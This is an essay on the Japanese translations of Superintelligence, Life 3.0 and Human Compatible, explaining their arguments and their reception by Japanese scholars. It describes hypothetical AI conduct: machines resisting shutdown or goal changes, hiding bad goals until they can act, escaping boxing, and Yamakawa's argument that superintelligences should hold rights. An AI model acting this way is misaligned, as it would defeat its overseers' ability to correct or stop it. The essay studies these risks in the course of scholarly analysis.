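# The Japanese editions of Superintelligence, Life 3.0 and Human Compatible and how they were received

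## What do the three books argue?

*Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0* and *Human Compatible* are three English-language books about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published the first in 2014. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, published the second in 2017, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published the third in 2019. Japanese translations of all three came out between 2017 and 2021. By then Japanese readers already had a number of books on the singularity (シンギュラリティ), the predicted point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes extremely rapid. Many writers place it in 2045. A common view is that the three translated books drew far less attention in Japan than those earlier books.

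The worry the three authors share doesn't depend on a date, or on machines coming to hate people. They think a very capable machine with the wrong goal would be dangerous simply because it would be good at reaching that goal. Two terms recur. The control problem is the problem of keeping an AI more capable than its makers from acting against their interests. Value alignment means making an AI's goals match what people actually want. ("Goal" and "want", said of a machine, are shorthand for the outcomes its choices tend to bring about.)

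### *Superintelligence*

A superintelligence (超知能, or スーパーインテリジェンス) is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Bostrom (2003) used nearly the same definition a decade earlier in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He excluded IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, because it is clever in only one narrow field, and the scientific community, because it is too loosely joined to count as one intellect.

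The argument starts from an idea that the British mathematician Irving Good published in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beats people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom gives no date for its start and allows that human-level AI might take centuries. But he suggested in 2003 that the step from there to superintelligence might take days rather than years, which would leave people little time to notice a mistake and correct it.

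Whether a mistake is likely depends on what the machine is trying to do. On this point the book relies on two theses that Bostrom (2012) had already worked out in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The book was mildly criticised on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) for never spelling out this distinction. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and this skill doesn't determine an agent's final goals. He gives deliberately silly examples, such as a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi, or make paperclips. He thinks such a machine would be easier to build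 than one with human values.

Bostrom has several answers to the objection that a truly intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless, or that killing is wrong. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, knowing more need not change what an agent wants. If he was wrong, a strong enough standing desire could still override the belief. And even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, a machine could be superb at planning and still be unable to grasp them. These answers defend the thesis as a claim about which minds are possible, but leave open how likely any actual project is to produce a bad one.

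The instrumental convergence thesis supplies the danger. Whatever an agent's final goal, some intermediate goals help with nearly all of them, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists five:

- staying in existence, since an agent that no longer exists cannot advance its goal;
- keeping its final goal unchanged, since a future self with another goal would not pursue the present one;
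- becoming more intelligent;
- getting better technology;
- acquiring resources.

Modest goals offer limited protection. An agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using matter and energy to recheck the count if it had no better use for them. Bostrom concedes some exceptions. An agent might rewrite its own goals to become a trustworthy trading partner, and an agent with equally powerful rivals may find no resources left that are easy to take. The thesis predicts only an agent's subgoals, not its particular actions.

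Together, the two theses imply that a machine built to calculate pi has reason to treat people as raw material or as an obstacle. It also has reason to behave well for as long as it depends on them. Bostrom writes that its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" if its situation changed so that it could expect to calculate more digits by destroying humanity. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to establish safety by testing, because a machine that is only waiting for such a change could have the same record of good conduct as one with good goals.

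This creates the control problem, and Bostrom sorts the remedies into two groups. Capability control limits what the AI can do, for instance by "boxing" it, which means cutting it off from the internet and narrowing its contact with people. Motivation selection shapes what the AI wants. He regards limits as temporary at best, because human guards would be up against something cleverer than they are. He therefore relies mainly on motivation selection, but goals that sound harmless tend to have unforeseen results once programmers turn them into code. The book opens with a fable about why the control problem should be solved before the AI is built. Some sparrows set out to find an owl's egg and raise the owl as a servant, and only one of them, Scronkfinkle, wants to work out how to tame an owl before they bring one home.

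### *Life 3.0*

Tegmark's book is the broadest of the three and the easiest to review without mentioning any of this. Its title comes from a three-stage scheme that Tegmark sets out in *The Third Stage Of Life?*, a published extract. He defines life as any process that can maintain its complexity and replicate. In life 1.0, such as bacteria, evolution produces both the body ("hardware") and the behaviour ("software"). For example, a bacterium swims towards sugar because of a rule in its DNA, not because it learned to. Humans are life 2.0. Evolution still produces the body, but people acquire most of their software by learning. Tegmark estimates that a person's synapses hold about 100 terabytes of information, compared with roughly one gigabyte in their DNA. Life 3.0 would also design its own hardware, and advanced AI is the obvious candidate.

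Life 3.0 opens with a short story (Tegmark, 2017). A company's secret Omega team switches on an AI named Prometheus at nine o'clock on a Friday morning. Prometheus is good at one thing, programming AI systems, and by ten it has redesigned itself. Within days it earns about a million dollars a day doing small online jobs under false names. The team moves on to animated films, then new technology through front companies, then news channels and education, which they use to win elections for parties that weaken national governments. In the end, a single alliance under Omega control runs the planet.

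The team keeps Prometheus under control throughout this story, though readers may mistake it for a tale about AI out of control. Prometheus has no internet connection, and the code it writes runs inside a stripped-down simulated computer, nicknamed Pandora's Box, whose memory the team wipes after each task. The team even gives up a fortune in computer games because the games would need freer access to customers' machines. A handful of people nobody elected still end up ruling the world. Tegmark turns to versions in which Prometheus itself takes over only in a later chapter.

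He then sketches twelve possible aftermaths. They include a libertarian utopia, an egalitarian utopia, a "benevolent dictator", a "protector god", an "enslaved god" that people confine and put to work, a "zookeeper" AI, "conquerors" that wipe out humanity, and a return to pre-industrial life. He asks readers which they would want, and doesn't predict which will happen. The book also has chapters on jobs, weapons, consciousness and the far future of the cosmos.

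The alignment argument takes up one part of the seventh chapter of *Life 3.0*, which was published separately as *Friendly AI* (Tegmark, 2017) when the book came out. Tegmark writes there that "the real risk with AGI isn't malice but competence" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people in all areas). He illustrates instrumental convergence with a computer-game robot whose only goal is to save sheep from a wolf. To do this, it has to avoid bombs, explore the map and pick up a gun, so it acquires the subgoals of self-preservation, curiosity and getting resources, though none of these is part of its original goal. He divides the task of alignment into three parts.

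The AI must first learn people's goals. A passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible may arrive covered in vomit and chased by helicopters, because people don't think to mention wishes that everyone shares. The AI can also learn from watching what people do, but a single act is ambiguous. A firefighter who runs into a burning house might want to save a baby or to get warm.

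The AI must also adopt human goals. It could understand them without adopting them, just as voters can know what a politician wants without wanting it too. There may be only a short period when the AI is intelligent enough to understand human goals but still too weak to stop people from installing them. One way around this would be "corrigibility", a design in which the AI doesn't resist when people shut it down and change its goals.

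Last, the AI must keep the goals as it grows more intelligent. Bostrom counts the preservation of final goals among the convergent subgoals, but Tegmark is more worried, because a better understanding of the world can make a goal meaningless. For example, an AI told to maximise the number of human souls that reach heaven might discover that there are no souls. Tegmark also compares the AI to a person whom ants had built to improve anthills, and doubts that the person would stay interested in anthills. He calls all three tasks unsolved.

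### *Human Compatible*

In *Human Compatible*, Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, objects to how the field defines success. Researchers give a machine an objective and count it as intelligent to the extent that it achieves that objective. Russell (2022) later restated the book's case in *If We Succeed*, where he called this approach the "standard model" and judged it a mistake. It works in Go, where the rules define winning. In the wider world, nobody can write down everything people care about, and a more capable machine pursues the incomplete version more effectively. It may also act to stop anyone from interfering. On this account, a highly competent machine could cause a catastrophe without being conscious or rebelling, simply because people failed to specify its goal correctly.

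His alternative is three principles, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, restate compactly:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell means his three principles as guidance for developers, not as rules to program into a robot, though they look much like Isaac Asimov's laws. The second principle is unusual because engineers normally try to remove a machine's uncertainty about its objective. Russell wants to keep that uncertainty because it makes the machine defer to people.

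The mathematical form of the idea is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, defines it as a game between a human and a robot. Both players' rewards depend on the human's preferences, but only the human knows these at the start. The robot begins with a range of guesses about them and revises its guesses as it watches the human. Because the human knows the robot is watching, she may choose actions that teach it, and the robot may ask questions. These behaviours follow from solving the game and don't have to be programmed individually.

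The best-known result concerns the off-switch. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its switch because, as Russell likes to put it, it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what changes when the machine is unsure of the objective. For example, a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let its owner approve it or switch the robot off.

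| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Leaving the choice to the owner is worth 0.6 × 10 = +6, because she lets the good action through and stops the bad one. So the robot does best by leaving its off-switch alone, even without an instinct to obey, because the owner's decision whether to use the switch gives it useful information. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through Russell's own example from the book, in which an assistant must decide whether to book an expensive hotel whose value to its owner could lie anywhere from −40 to +60. Booking outright is worth 10 on average, and asking first is worth 18.

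All this assumes that the human judges correctly. If the owner in the table tossed a coin, asking would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. If she made the wrong call with probability *e*, asking would be worth 6 − 14*e*, which is positive as long as *e* is below about 43 per cent. This generous margin shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more certain. Neth changes the hotel's range to between −10 and +90, which makes the assistant 90 per cent sure that its owner would like it. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking 40.5, so the assistant would book without asking if the chance that her answer is misleading were even slightly above 1.2 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised the difficulty, noting that nobody should show a big red off-switch to a toddler alone in a self-driving car. The theorem therefore gives Russell no guarantee that a machine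 will defer, but it shows that uncertainty gives the machine a reason to, which is stronger when people judge well and the machine is less sure.

Assistance games are also generally too hard to solve exactly, though Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a class of games that a robot can solve exactly because well-chosen actions reveal the goal in a single step. Russell acknowledges further gaps. People act against their own preferences, as losing chess players do when they blunder. Their preferences change, and a machine might quietly change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. People's preferences also conflict, and some people are malicious and would leave out the safeguards.

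### How this differs from a singularity forecast

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, did most to spread the word "singularity". Its central claim is a prediction that people will merge with their machines and multiply their own intelligence. Kurzweil sets the date at 2045 by extrapolating from the accelerating growth of computing.

The control and alignment arguments are conditional: if someone builds such a machine and its goals are wrong, people may be unable to correct it. The arguments don't depend on whether the machine is built in 2045 or 2100. A more optimistic picture of the future doesn't weaken them unless it includes a reason to expect the machine's goals to be right. Predicting that humans will merge with machines avoids the question, since it assumes that the superior intelligence will be partly ourselves.

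The two kinds of book overlap, so readers have some reason to group them together. Bostrom used the phrase "singularity hypothesis" in 2003 for the sudden arrival of superintelligence, and Tegmark mentions that the writer Vernor Vinge called the intelligence explosion a singularity. The singularity label fits Russell least. He expects no single moment when AI overtakes human intelligence, because abilities vary too much from task to task to measure on one scale.

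### What counts as engaging with the arguments

A writer who reports only Bostrom's fear that AI could end humanity names the control problem without explaining it. The writer also has to explain why a machine with a harmless-sounding goal and no ill will would resist being switched off or take resources that people need. Without that explanation, the fear sounds like a film plot. Anyone writing about Russell has to explain why a machine that is unsure of its objective would accept correction, and anyone writing about Tegmark has to explain how a machine that has learned what people want differs from one that has adopted those wants as its own.

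A writer argues for or against a book by taking a position on one of the steps. Two critics of *Human Compatible* did this in October 2019. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, wrote in the *New York Times* that general intelligence could not exist without common sense and social judgment. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute wrote in *Nature* that he saw no intelligence in Russell's imagined machine that removes acid from the oceans and suffocates everyone in the process. Both were denying the orthogonality thesis, whether or not they named it. A critic could also doubt the intelligence explosion, defend boxing, or ask whose preferences Russell's machine would serve when people disagree. Agreement also counts if the writer gives reasons.

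An article that discusses lost jobs, machine consciousness or whether 2045 is the right year may be good without addressing the books' argument. A writer who replies that superintelligence is impossible or very far off does address a premise. But Bostrom had argued in 2003 that even a small probability would justify serious thought, given the stakes, and Russell adds that nobody knows how long the safety work will take, so a critic who relies entirely on timing still needs to answer both points.

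## How were the three books published in Japan?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was the first of the three books to appear in Japanese. Nikkei Publishing released it as *スーパーインテリジェンス* in November 2017 (ボストロム, 2017), more than three years after the English original and three months after *Life 3.0* came out in English. Misuzu Shobo published Russell's *Human Compatible* as *AI新生* in April 2021 (ラッセル, 2021). Most of the details below come from the catalogue records for these two translations at the National Diet Library, Japan's national library.

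Tegmark's *Life 3.0* also came out in Japanese during these years. A search for the translation found only the English edition, listed in CiNii, the shared catalogue of Japan's university libraries. The table therefore gives little more than the Japanese title.

| | *Superintelligence* | *Life 3.0* | *Human Compatible* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese title | スーパーインテリジェンス 超絶AIと人類の命運 | LIFE3.0 人工知能時代に人間であるということ | AI新生 人間互換の知能をつくる |
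| Literal meaning | Superintelligence: transcendent AI and the fate of humanity | Life 3.0: what it is to be human in the age of artificial intelligence | AI reborn: making human-compatible intelligence |
| Publisher | Nikkei Publishing | no record found | Misuzu Shobo |
| Translator | Kurahone Akira | no record found | Matsui Nobuhiko |
| Date | November 2017 | no record found | April 2021 |
| Pages | 717 | no record found | 306, plus 41 at the back |
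| Price before tax | 2,800 yen | no record found | 3,500 yen |
| Months after the original | about 40 | not known | about 18 |

### Dates, length and price

Bostrom's book took more than twice as long as Russell's to reach Japanese readers. The English editions came out more than five years apart, in July 2014 and October 2019, but the Japanese editions were less than three and a half years apart. Two books from two publishers are too few to show a trend, especially since Kurahone had a much longer translation to finish.

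Before tax, Misuzu's edition of Russell's book cost 25 per cent more than Nikkei's edition of Bostrom's. With consumption tax, a buyer paid 3,024 yen for Bostrom in 2017, when the rate was 8 per cent, and 3,850 yen for Russell in 2021, when it was 10 per cent. Per page, Russell's book was over two and a half times as expensive, at about 10 yen (11.4 without the 41 separately numbered pages at the back) compared with about 3.9 for Bostrom's. But page counts depend heavily on layout. Both English originals have about 350 pages, and Misuzu's edition is almost exactly that long, while Nikkei's is twice as long. If the two books contain roughly the same amount of text, the price of the whole book is the fairer comparison.

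Both records are for printed books, and neither shows whether the publisher has reprinted the book, sold it as an e-book or let it go out of print.

### What the titles keep and lose

Bostrom's English subtitle, *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, roughly summarizes the book's contents: how superintelligence might arise, why it would be dangerous, and what people could do about it. Nikkei replaced it with "transcendent AI and the fate of humanity". The word for "fate", 命運 (*meiun*), often concerns whether something will survive, so the Japanese subtitle still conveys much of the danger. But it leaves out the strategies, and "fate" suggests something that happens to people, although much of the book is about what they should do beforehand.

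The word 超絶 (*chōzetsu*), "transcendent" or "beyond all comparison", makes the title more sensational. Musicians use it to describe dazzling technique, and in casual speech it can mean little more than "super". The main title is the English word "superintelligence" written in Japanese phonetic script, although Japanese has its own word for it, 超知能. Kurahone also kept the English loanword in the headings of the second and third chapters, on the paths to superintelligence and the forms it might take. Searching only for 超知能 could therefore miss some discussions of the book.

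The chapter headings are closer to Bostrom's original wording than the cover is. The book still opens with the story of the sparrows and their owl, under a heading that means roughly "the story of the sparrow village, with no end in sight". "Paths" reappears in the heading of chapter two. Chapter four, "The kinetics of an intelligence explosion" in English, becomes "The speed of the intelligence explosion", which is plainer and loses little of the meaning.

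Misuzu changed Russell's title more. The English subtitle includes the problem of control, but the Japanese title replaces this with a task, "making human-compatible intelligence", which suits the constructive half of the book. The new main title adds 新生 (*shinsei*), meaning rebirth or a new start, which suits Russell's attack on the "standard model". But someone browsing who doesn't know Russell's argument could easily take *AI新生* for a book about the recent boom in AI.

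"Compatible" is hard to translate. In English it applies both to people who get on well and to computer equipment, and Russell's title plays on both senses. The Japanese 互換 (*gokan*), written with the characters for "mutual" and "exchange", is used mostly for equipment. Engineers use it to describe a part or program that can stand in for another. Read very literally, 人間互換の知能 could mean an intelligence that can replace a person, which is far from what Russell wants. In its notice for the book, Misuzu writes of coexistence, which points readers away from that meaning.

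The Japanese edition of *Life 3.0* keeps Tegmark's subtitle, *Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, almost word for word. Unlike the English subtitles of the other two books, it doesn't mention danger or a problem of control. None of the Japanese covers uses the word "danger" or "control", and only Bostrom's "fate of humanity" hints that something could go badly wrong.

Another Japanese book has a title very similar to that of Russell's. In August 2022 Bungeishunju published Kobayashi and Shinomoto's *AI Shinsei* (2022), a shinsho, which is a cheap, short pocket paperback that introduces a topic to general readers. The University of Tokyo, where Kobayashi Ryota teaches, gives the title in Roman letters, so *Shinsei* could be 新生, as on Russell's cover, 新世 ("new age"), or another spelling with the same pronunciation. The book otherwise has little in common with Russell's. It explains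 what AI can recognise and generate, describes its use in farming, factories and shops, and then tells the history of the field. Anyone counting mentions of "AI Shinsei" after the summer of 2022 has to check which book the writer meant.

### How the publishers presented them

Nikkei Publishing was the book-publishing arm of the *Nihon Keizai Shimbun*, Japan's main business newspaper, and its natural customers were businesspeople who follow technology. Misuzu Shobo is a smaller house known for demanding translated books in the humanities and sciences. For example, it published the cosmologist John Barrow's *Theories of Everything* in 1999, according to *ジョン・D・バロウ*, a bibliography of Barrow's work in Japanese. Iwanami Shoten and Sōshisha also published translations of Barrow's books. The library's cataloguers marked both AI books as for general readers and classed them under artificial intelligence,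 not philosophy. They gave Russell's book a second subject heading, "science and society".

Japanese publishers register a short notice for each new book in a trade database, and the National Diet Library reproduces it. In its notice for Bostrom's Superintelligence, Nikkei gave no argument but asked what on earth would happen when an AI far more intelligent than people appeared, and announced that a book the whole world was talking about had come out in Japanese "at last". Oxford University Press, which sells the English edition in Japan, summarized Bostrom's argument in its own description. People dominate other animals because they have cleverer brains, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. A machine with a better brain could put people in the gorillas' position. But people make the first move, so the question is whether they can set starting conditions that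 let them survive.

Oxford asks what people should do, while Nikkei asks what will happen, which readers of a singularity forecast also want to know. A shop customer who read only Nikkei's notice would have had little reason to expect anything other than such a forecast. The comparison is a little unfair, because Nikkei had room for only two sentences and may have explained more on the jacket.

In the first of its two sentences on Russell, Misuzu quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel prize in economics, calling the book a fresh solution. In the second, it promised that an authority on AI would connect ethics, game theory and algorithms and offer a vision of coexistence with people. The mention of game theory hints at Russell's assistance games, but the notice omits the threat from AI. The English publicity, reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Human Compatible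 has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023), states that superior intelligence could be the last event in human history and that Russell has come to see his own field as an existential threat. It also quotes Kahneman, but there he calls the book the most important he had read in quite some time.

Misuzu emphasized the hopeful side of Russell's *Human Compatible*, but the book's English publicity had already combined alarm with reassurance. Penguin's English paperback carried praise from the astronomer Martin Rees for avoiding both hype and scaremongering, and from the *Wall Street Journal* for its dry wit.

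Even in English, the publicity for Tegmark's *Life 3.0* gave little space to the alignment argument. The publisher followed an endorsement from Stephen Hawking with a list of questions about jobs, autonomous weapons and whether machines might replace people. Only one question was about making sure that AI systems do what people want, and it was framed in terms of crashes, malfunctions and hacking. Those are problems of reliability, whereas Tegmark worries about AI that competently pursues the wrong goals.

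Neither Nikkei nor Misuzu seems to have added a Japanese expert. Publishers of difficult translations sometimes ask a local scholar to check the text or write a commentary, and credit that person beside the translator. The library's records for Bostrom's and Russell's books credit only an author and a translator, though either book could have an uncredited translator's afterword. Bungeishunju, by contrast, named Amari Shunichi, a Japanese pioneer of AI research, as editorial supervisor of Kobayashi and Shinomoto's pocket book. Amari also took part in its closing discussion on whether AI could ever surpass people.

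Russell wrote an afterword of his own for a British reissue in September 2023. Misuzu's edition, published 29 months earlier, does not include it. The British publisher also used Russell's BBC Reith Lectures as a selling point on the reissue, but he gave them at the end of 2021, after Misuzu's edition had come out.

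## Which Japanese scholars took up the control and alignment arguments?

Neither Japanese publisher seems to have asked a local scholar to introduce its edition. Several Japanese philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers have written about machines that people might fail to control, but hardly any seem to have drawn on Bostrom, Tegmark or Russell. The search for such writing did not cover papers in J-STAGE or CiNii, Japan's main academic indexes, so other scholars may well have used the books in papers listed there.

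### Philosophers who set superintelligence aside

The philosopher Suzuki Takayuki wrote on the first page of his preface to a 2023 collection of essays on living with AI that people now discussed hostile superintelligence and mass unemployment as realistic problems, though both had recently sounded like science fiction. On page vi he wrote that computers are already so strong at go and shogi (Japanese chess) that a machine with better general intelligence than ours might appear one day. He asked whether people could control such a machine if it acted against their wishes or turned hostile. He reported that pessimists think they could not, and want researchers to stop any work that could lead to one.

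Suzuki mentioned the control problem here but gave no reason why the machine would act against anyone's wishes, and "hostile" suggests a motive that Bostrom's pi-calculating machine doesn't have. The three books don't propose the pessimists' ban, either. Bostrom wants people to solve the control problem before they build a superintelligence, and Russell wants engineers to build machines on a different principle.

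Suzuki then left the question alone because he wanted the essays to deal with what lies between today's practical disputes and the distant future. He distinguished AI as an agent that could take a person's place from AI as a tool that extends what people can do, as fire, cars and mobile phones have. He thought the tool matters more for now. That is a reasonable choice of subject, but calling a machine a tool doesn't settle whether people can control it. Russell's objection to fixed objectives applies to any machine that chooses its own means to a goal someone else set. A program that runs a power grid at the lowest possible cost is a tool, and it may still sacrifice whatever its owners left out of its objective.

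In a footnote, Suzuki referred his readers to Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher at the University of Vienna, for the ethics of AI. Six scholars led by Naoe Kiyotaka of Tohoku University translated Coeckelbergh's *AI Ethics* as *AIの倫理学*. The second of its twelve chapters is called "Superintelligence, Monsters and the AI Apocalypse". Later chapters cover data, privacy, bias and policy, and the last is about climate change as the more urgent problem. The publisher, Maruzen, promised readers on the cover a way past exaggerated views of AI and nightmare scenarios.

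Naoe's team added a reading guide for Japanese readers, an obvious place to recommend the three translations, but no list of its titles was found to confirm whether they did. Suzuki dates the edition to 2021, and Misuzu published Russell's book only in April of that year, so his book may have come too late to be included.

Deguchi Yasuo, a philosopher at Kyoto University, started from a forecast of the singularity, which the university's notice for his book dates to 2045. The notice presents friendship as a third possibility besides AI dominating people or becoming their slave. The control argument concerns what the machine is trying to achieve, which comes before any of these relationships. A machine could understand its friends perfectly well without sharing their aims, just as the voters in Tegmark's example understand a politician without sharing the politician's aims.

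### Nishigaki on machines with goals of their own

Nishigaki Toru, a scholar of information, gave a reason for thinking that a machine can't have goals of its own. He set it out in *AI Genron* (2018), a book on the philosophical foundations of AI, which Yamamoto Katsuya, in *Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron*, reviewed chapter by chapter. The argument has three premises:

1. People outside a machine fix the rules by which it works, and they can in principle observe and predict what it will do.
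2. A living thing changes its own rules as it adapts to its surroundings. It also changes the rules by which it makes those changes, and no outside observer can follow or predict how.
3. Only a system that does this is autonomous, and free will and responsibility require autonomy.

Every AI is therefore "heteronomous", meaning its rules come from outside. Nishigaki doesn't think machine learning changes this. When Google's researchers announced that a program had learned to recognise cats, enthusiasts thought it had formed a concept by itself. Nishigaki replied that its groupings of images merely happened to coincide with ours, and that concepts depend on more than appearance. Japanese supermarkets, for example, sell the same fish as *hamachi* if farmed and *buri* if wild.

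So if a machine seems to have purposes, someone has made it look like a subject. Nishigaki fears that its owners will do this deliberately and present its output as an oracle, so that they can rule through it and avoid blame. Tegmark describes a similar danger in the opening story of Life 3.0, where the Omega team takes over the world with an obedient machine.

Bostrom could accept the first two premises and keep his whole argument. Programmers chose the final goal of the machine that calculates pi, and it never acquires another, so it is fully heteronomous in Nishigaki's sense. The danger comes from the subgoals that help it calculate more digits, and it would have those subgoals wherever its final goal came from. Bostrom's two theses concern how intelligence relates to goals, and neither requires the machine to be conscious or free.

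Russell would reply even more directly that the problem begins with a goal imposed from outside. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he traces the standard model to a long tradition in philosophy and economics that equates intelligence with choosing actions expected to achieve one's objectives. He rejects the model because people can seldom specify those objectives completely and correctly.

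Nishigaki's claim that a machine is predictable in principle is more promising, because people who can foresee what a machine will do can stop it. But he grants that prediction is hard in practice, and it would have to come early enough for someone to switch the machine off.

Nishigaki's best objection concerns ability. Drawing on the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux, he argues that a machine calculates probabilities over possibilities already contained in its past data, whereas a living thing has to survive in situations that have never occurred before and may respond with something wholly new. He therefore denies that a machine could surpass human intelligence. If he is right, nobody will ever build a superintelligence, and the control argument will never apply. Unlike his definition of autonomy, this premise about machines can be tested by seeing whether each new generation copes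 with unfamiliar problems.

He was arguing against Kurzweil, however, whom he accused of contradicting himself by hoping to reach perfect knowledge through a copy of the human brain, which is imperfect. Bostrom's and Russell's arguments require only a machine that plans better than the people trying to stop it, not a copied brain or perfect knowledge. Yamamoto, who found Nishigaki's definition of autonomy very convincing, didn't raise the possibility that a machine without autonomy could be dangerous because it plans better than those people.

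### Two AI researchers on purposes and control

Kurihara Satoshi, an AI researcher at Keio University, uses "autonomy" for something engineers can build. He explained why in about 2021, in an article for a journal of Japan's communications ministry whose title means roughly "What AI threat theories really are, and how people and AI can live together" (Kurihara, *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生*). By his definition, an autonomous system has its own purpose and chooses its actions to suit the situation, whereas an automatic washing machine only carries out steps toward its manufacturer's purpose. Robot vacuum cleaners and Sony's robot dog AIBO are therefore automatic, although they look as if they have wills of their own. Insects are close to automatic because they are born with their rules, while animals that learn are autonomous.

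Kurihara wants machines to become autonomous because he thinks AI can't live alongside people without adapting to them on the spot. He also thinks Japan has a chance to lead in this field, after falling well behind the United States and China in machine learning. He admits autonomous machines will be harder to control, and insists that they must never rewrite their own purposes.

Bostrom has nearly the opposite worry, that a capable machine would protect its purpose even if that purpose were wrong and people badly wanted to rewrite it. Kurihara's rule is right for a machine with good goals, where it matches the last of Tegmark's three tasks, but in a machine with bad goals it would lock the mistake in. Russell tries to avoid this dilemma with a design that fixes the objective but leaves the machine's beliefs about people's preferences open to correction. Kurihara does not say how engineers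 could enforce his rule or what they should do if they had set the wrong purpose.

He finds it odd that people treat controllability as a problem peculiar to AI. He points out that no engineer understands every line of a modern operating system, yet everyone uses one. He proposes having AI monitor AI, and accepts with regret that this will leave people less and less room to intervene. Someone would still have to give the monitoring system the right goal, so the alignment problem would remain.

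Kurihara's most original contribution is a case in which people lose control of machines that are not autonomous. Suppose that nearly every share-trading program has a rule to sell heavily when prices fall sharply, and that a few also sell when words such as "disaster" or "terrorism" suddenly become common on Twitter. A burst of alarming posts makes those few sell, which lowers prices and triggers some of the others, and within moments almost all of them are selling. Each program has done what its designer intended. Kurihara fears the same from swarms of armed drones, which would do far worse harm than financial loss. Bostrom's pi machine and Russell's hotel-booking assistant are single machines, and making each one safe wouldn't by itself prevent this kind of collapse.

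Yamakawa Hiroshi disputes a central assumption of the three books. He chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit that promotes AI modelled on the brain, and in 2017 he was also chief editor for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. He didn't rely on translations to learn about AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that Tegmark helped to found, published an interview with him, *Full Transcript* (2017), a month before Nikkei released Bostrom's book.

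In a one-page paper for a university symposium, *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI*, Yamakawa (2024) predicts that superintelligence will arrive in the near future, that people may be unable to control it, and that this puts human survival at risk. He adds that such machines may act to preserve themselves and achieve their goals, and may even "feel" pain in the sense of reacting to it. So far he is close to Bostrom, but he thinks that alignment research has reached its limits because it treats superintelligence as a mere tool to be controlled. He would recognise superintelligent machines as holders of rights and have humans and machines adjust to each other, which he calls "mutual alignment".

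The criticism fits Russell's first principle well. A machine whose only objective is to realise human preferences has no interests of its own to bargain over, which would be a serious moral defect in the design if the machine could suffer. But mutual alignment may not make people safer. Granting rights to Bostrom's pi machine gives it no reason to respect people's rights in return, unless it already cares about fairness or still needs their cooperation.

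Yamakawa's answer is an AI that mediates between people and superintelligent machines. He wants engineers to be ready to convert the earliest general AI into a form modelled on the human brain, fast enough to keep up with superintelligence. Because its workings would correspond to those of a brain, people could interpret its pain or empathy. It would help people and the other machines understand each other, carry on human culture, and argue for humanity's survival in a society of superintelligences. He also describes brain-like superintelligences as humanity's descendants, whose development people should support. The plan needs at least one very capable machine that is on humanity's side. Resembling a human brain is weak evidence of that, since people have often treated weaker groups badly.

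### Should rules cover machines that don't exist?

Japanese AI researchers and lawyers were arguing about control before any of the three translations appeared. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence set up an ethics committee in 2014. In *人工知能と倫理* ("AI and Ethics"), Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues (2016) told the society's members about similar efforts abroad. They mentioned the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and introduced the latter's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, as well known for "Friendly AI". Tegmark later used that phrase for his own alignment argument.

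In October of that year Hori Koichi, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, presented eight draft principles, including controllability, to a panel of the communications ministry (Hori, *「AI研究開発ガイドライン」へむけて*). Hori himself asked whether Japanese guidelines had any point when large American companies were so far ahead.

By July 2017 the panel was divided over whether its guidelines should apply to general AI. Hirano Susumu, a law professor at Chuo University who led the subcommittee on development principles, quoted parts of the minutes in an article written in August 2020 (Hirano, *汎用AIのソフトローと〈法と文学〉*). A large computer company, which he does not name, objected that nobody knew what general AI would be like or what risks it would bring, and said the panel could consider it once it was clearly on the way.

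Oya, a legal philosopher at Keio, answered that regulators usually do the reverse when uncertainty is large, including a technology until someone has shown it to be safe. Leaving general AI out would also invite developers to escape the principles by calling their products general AI. Nakagawa, an AI researcher at the research institute RIKEN, saw no need to separate general AI from other AI, since the principles were common sense for any system. The panel kept general AI within the scope of the principles.

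Oya's argument has the same form as Bostrom's fable of the sparrows and the owl. But in the minutes that Hirano quotes, the members argued about who should bear the burden of proof, which doesn't require a theory of machines' goals. The quoted minutes contain nothing about why a general AI would be hard to control.

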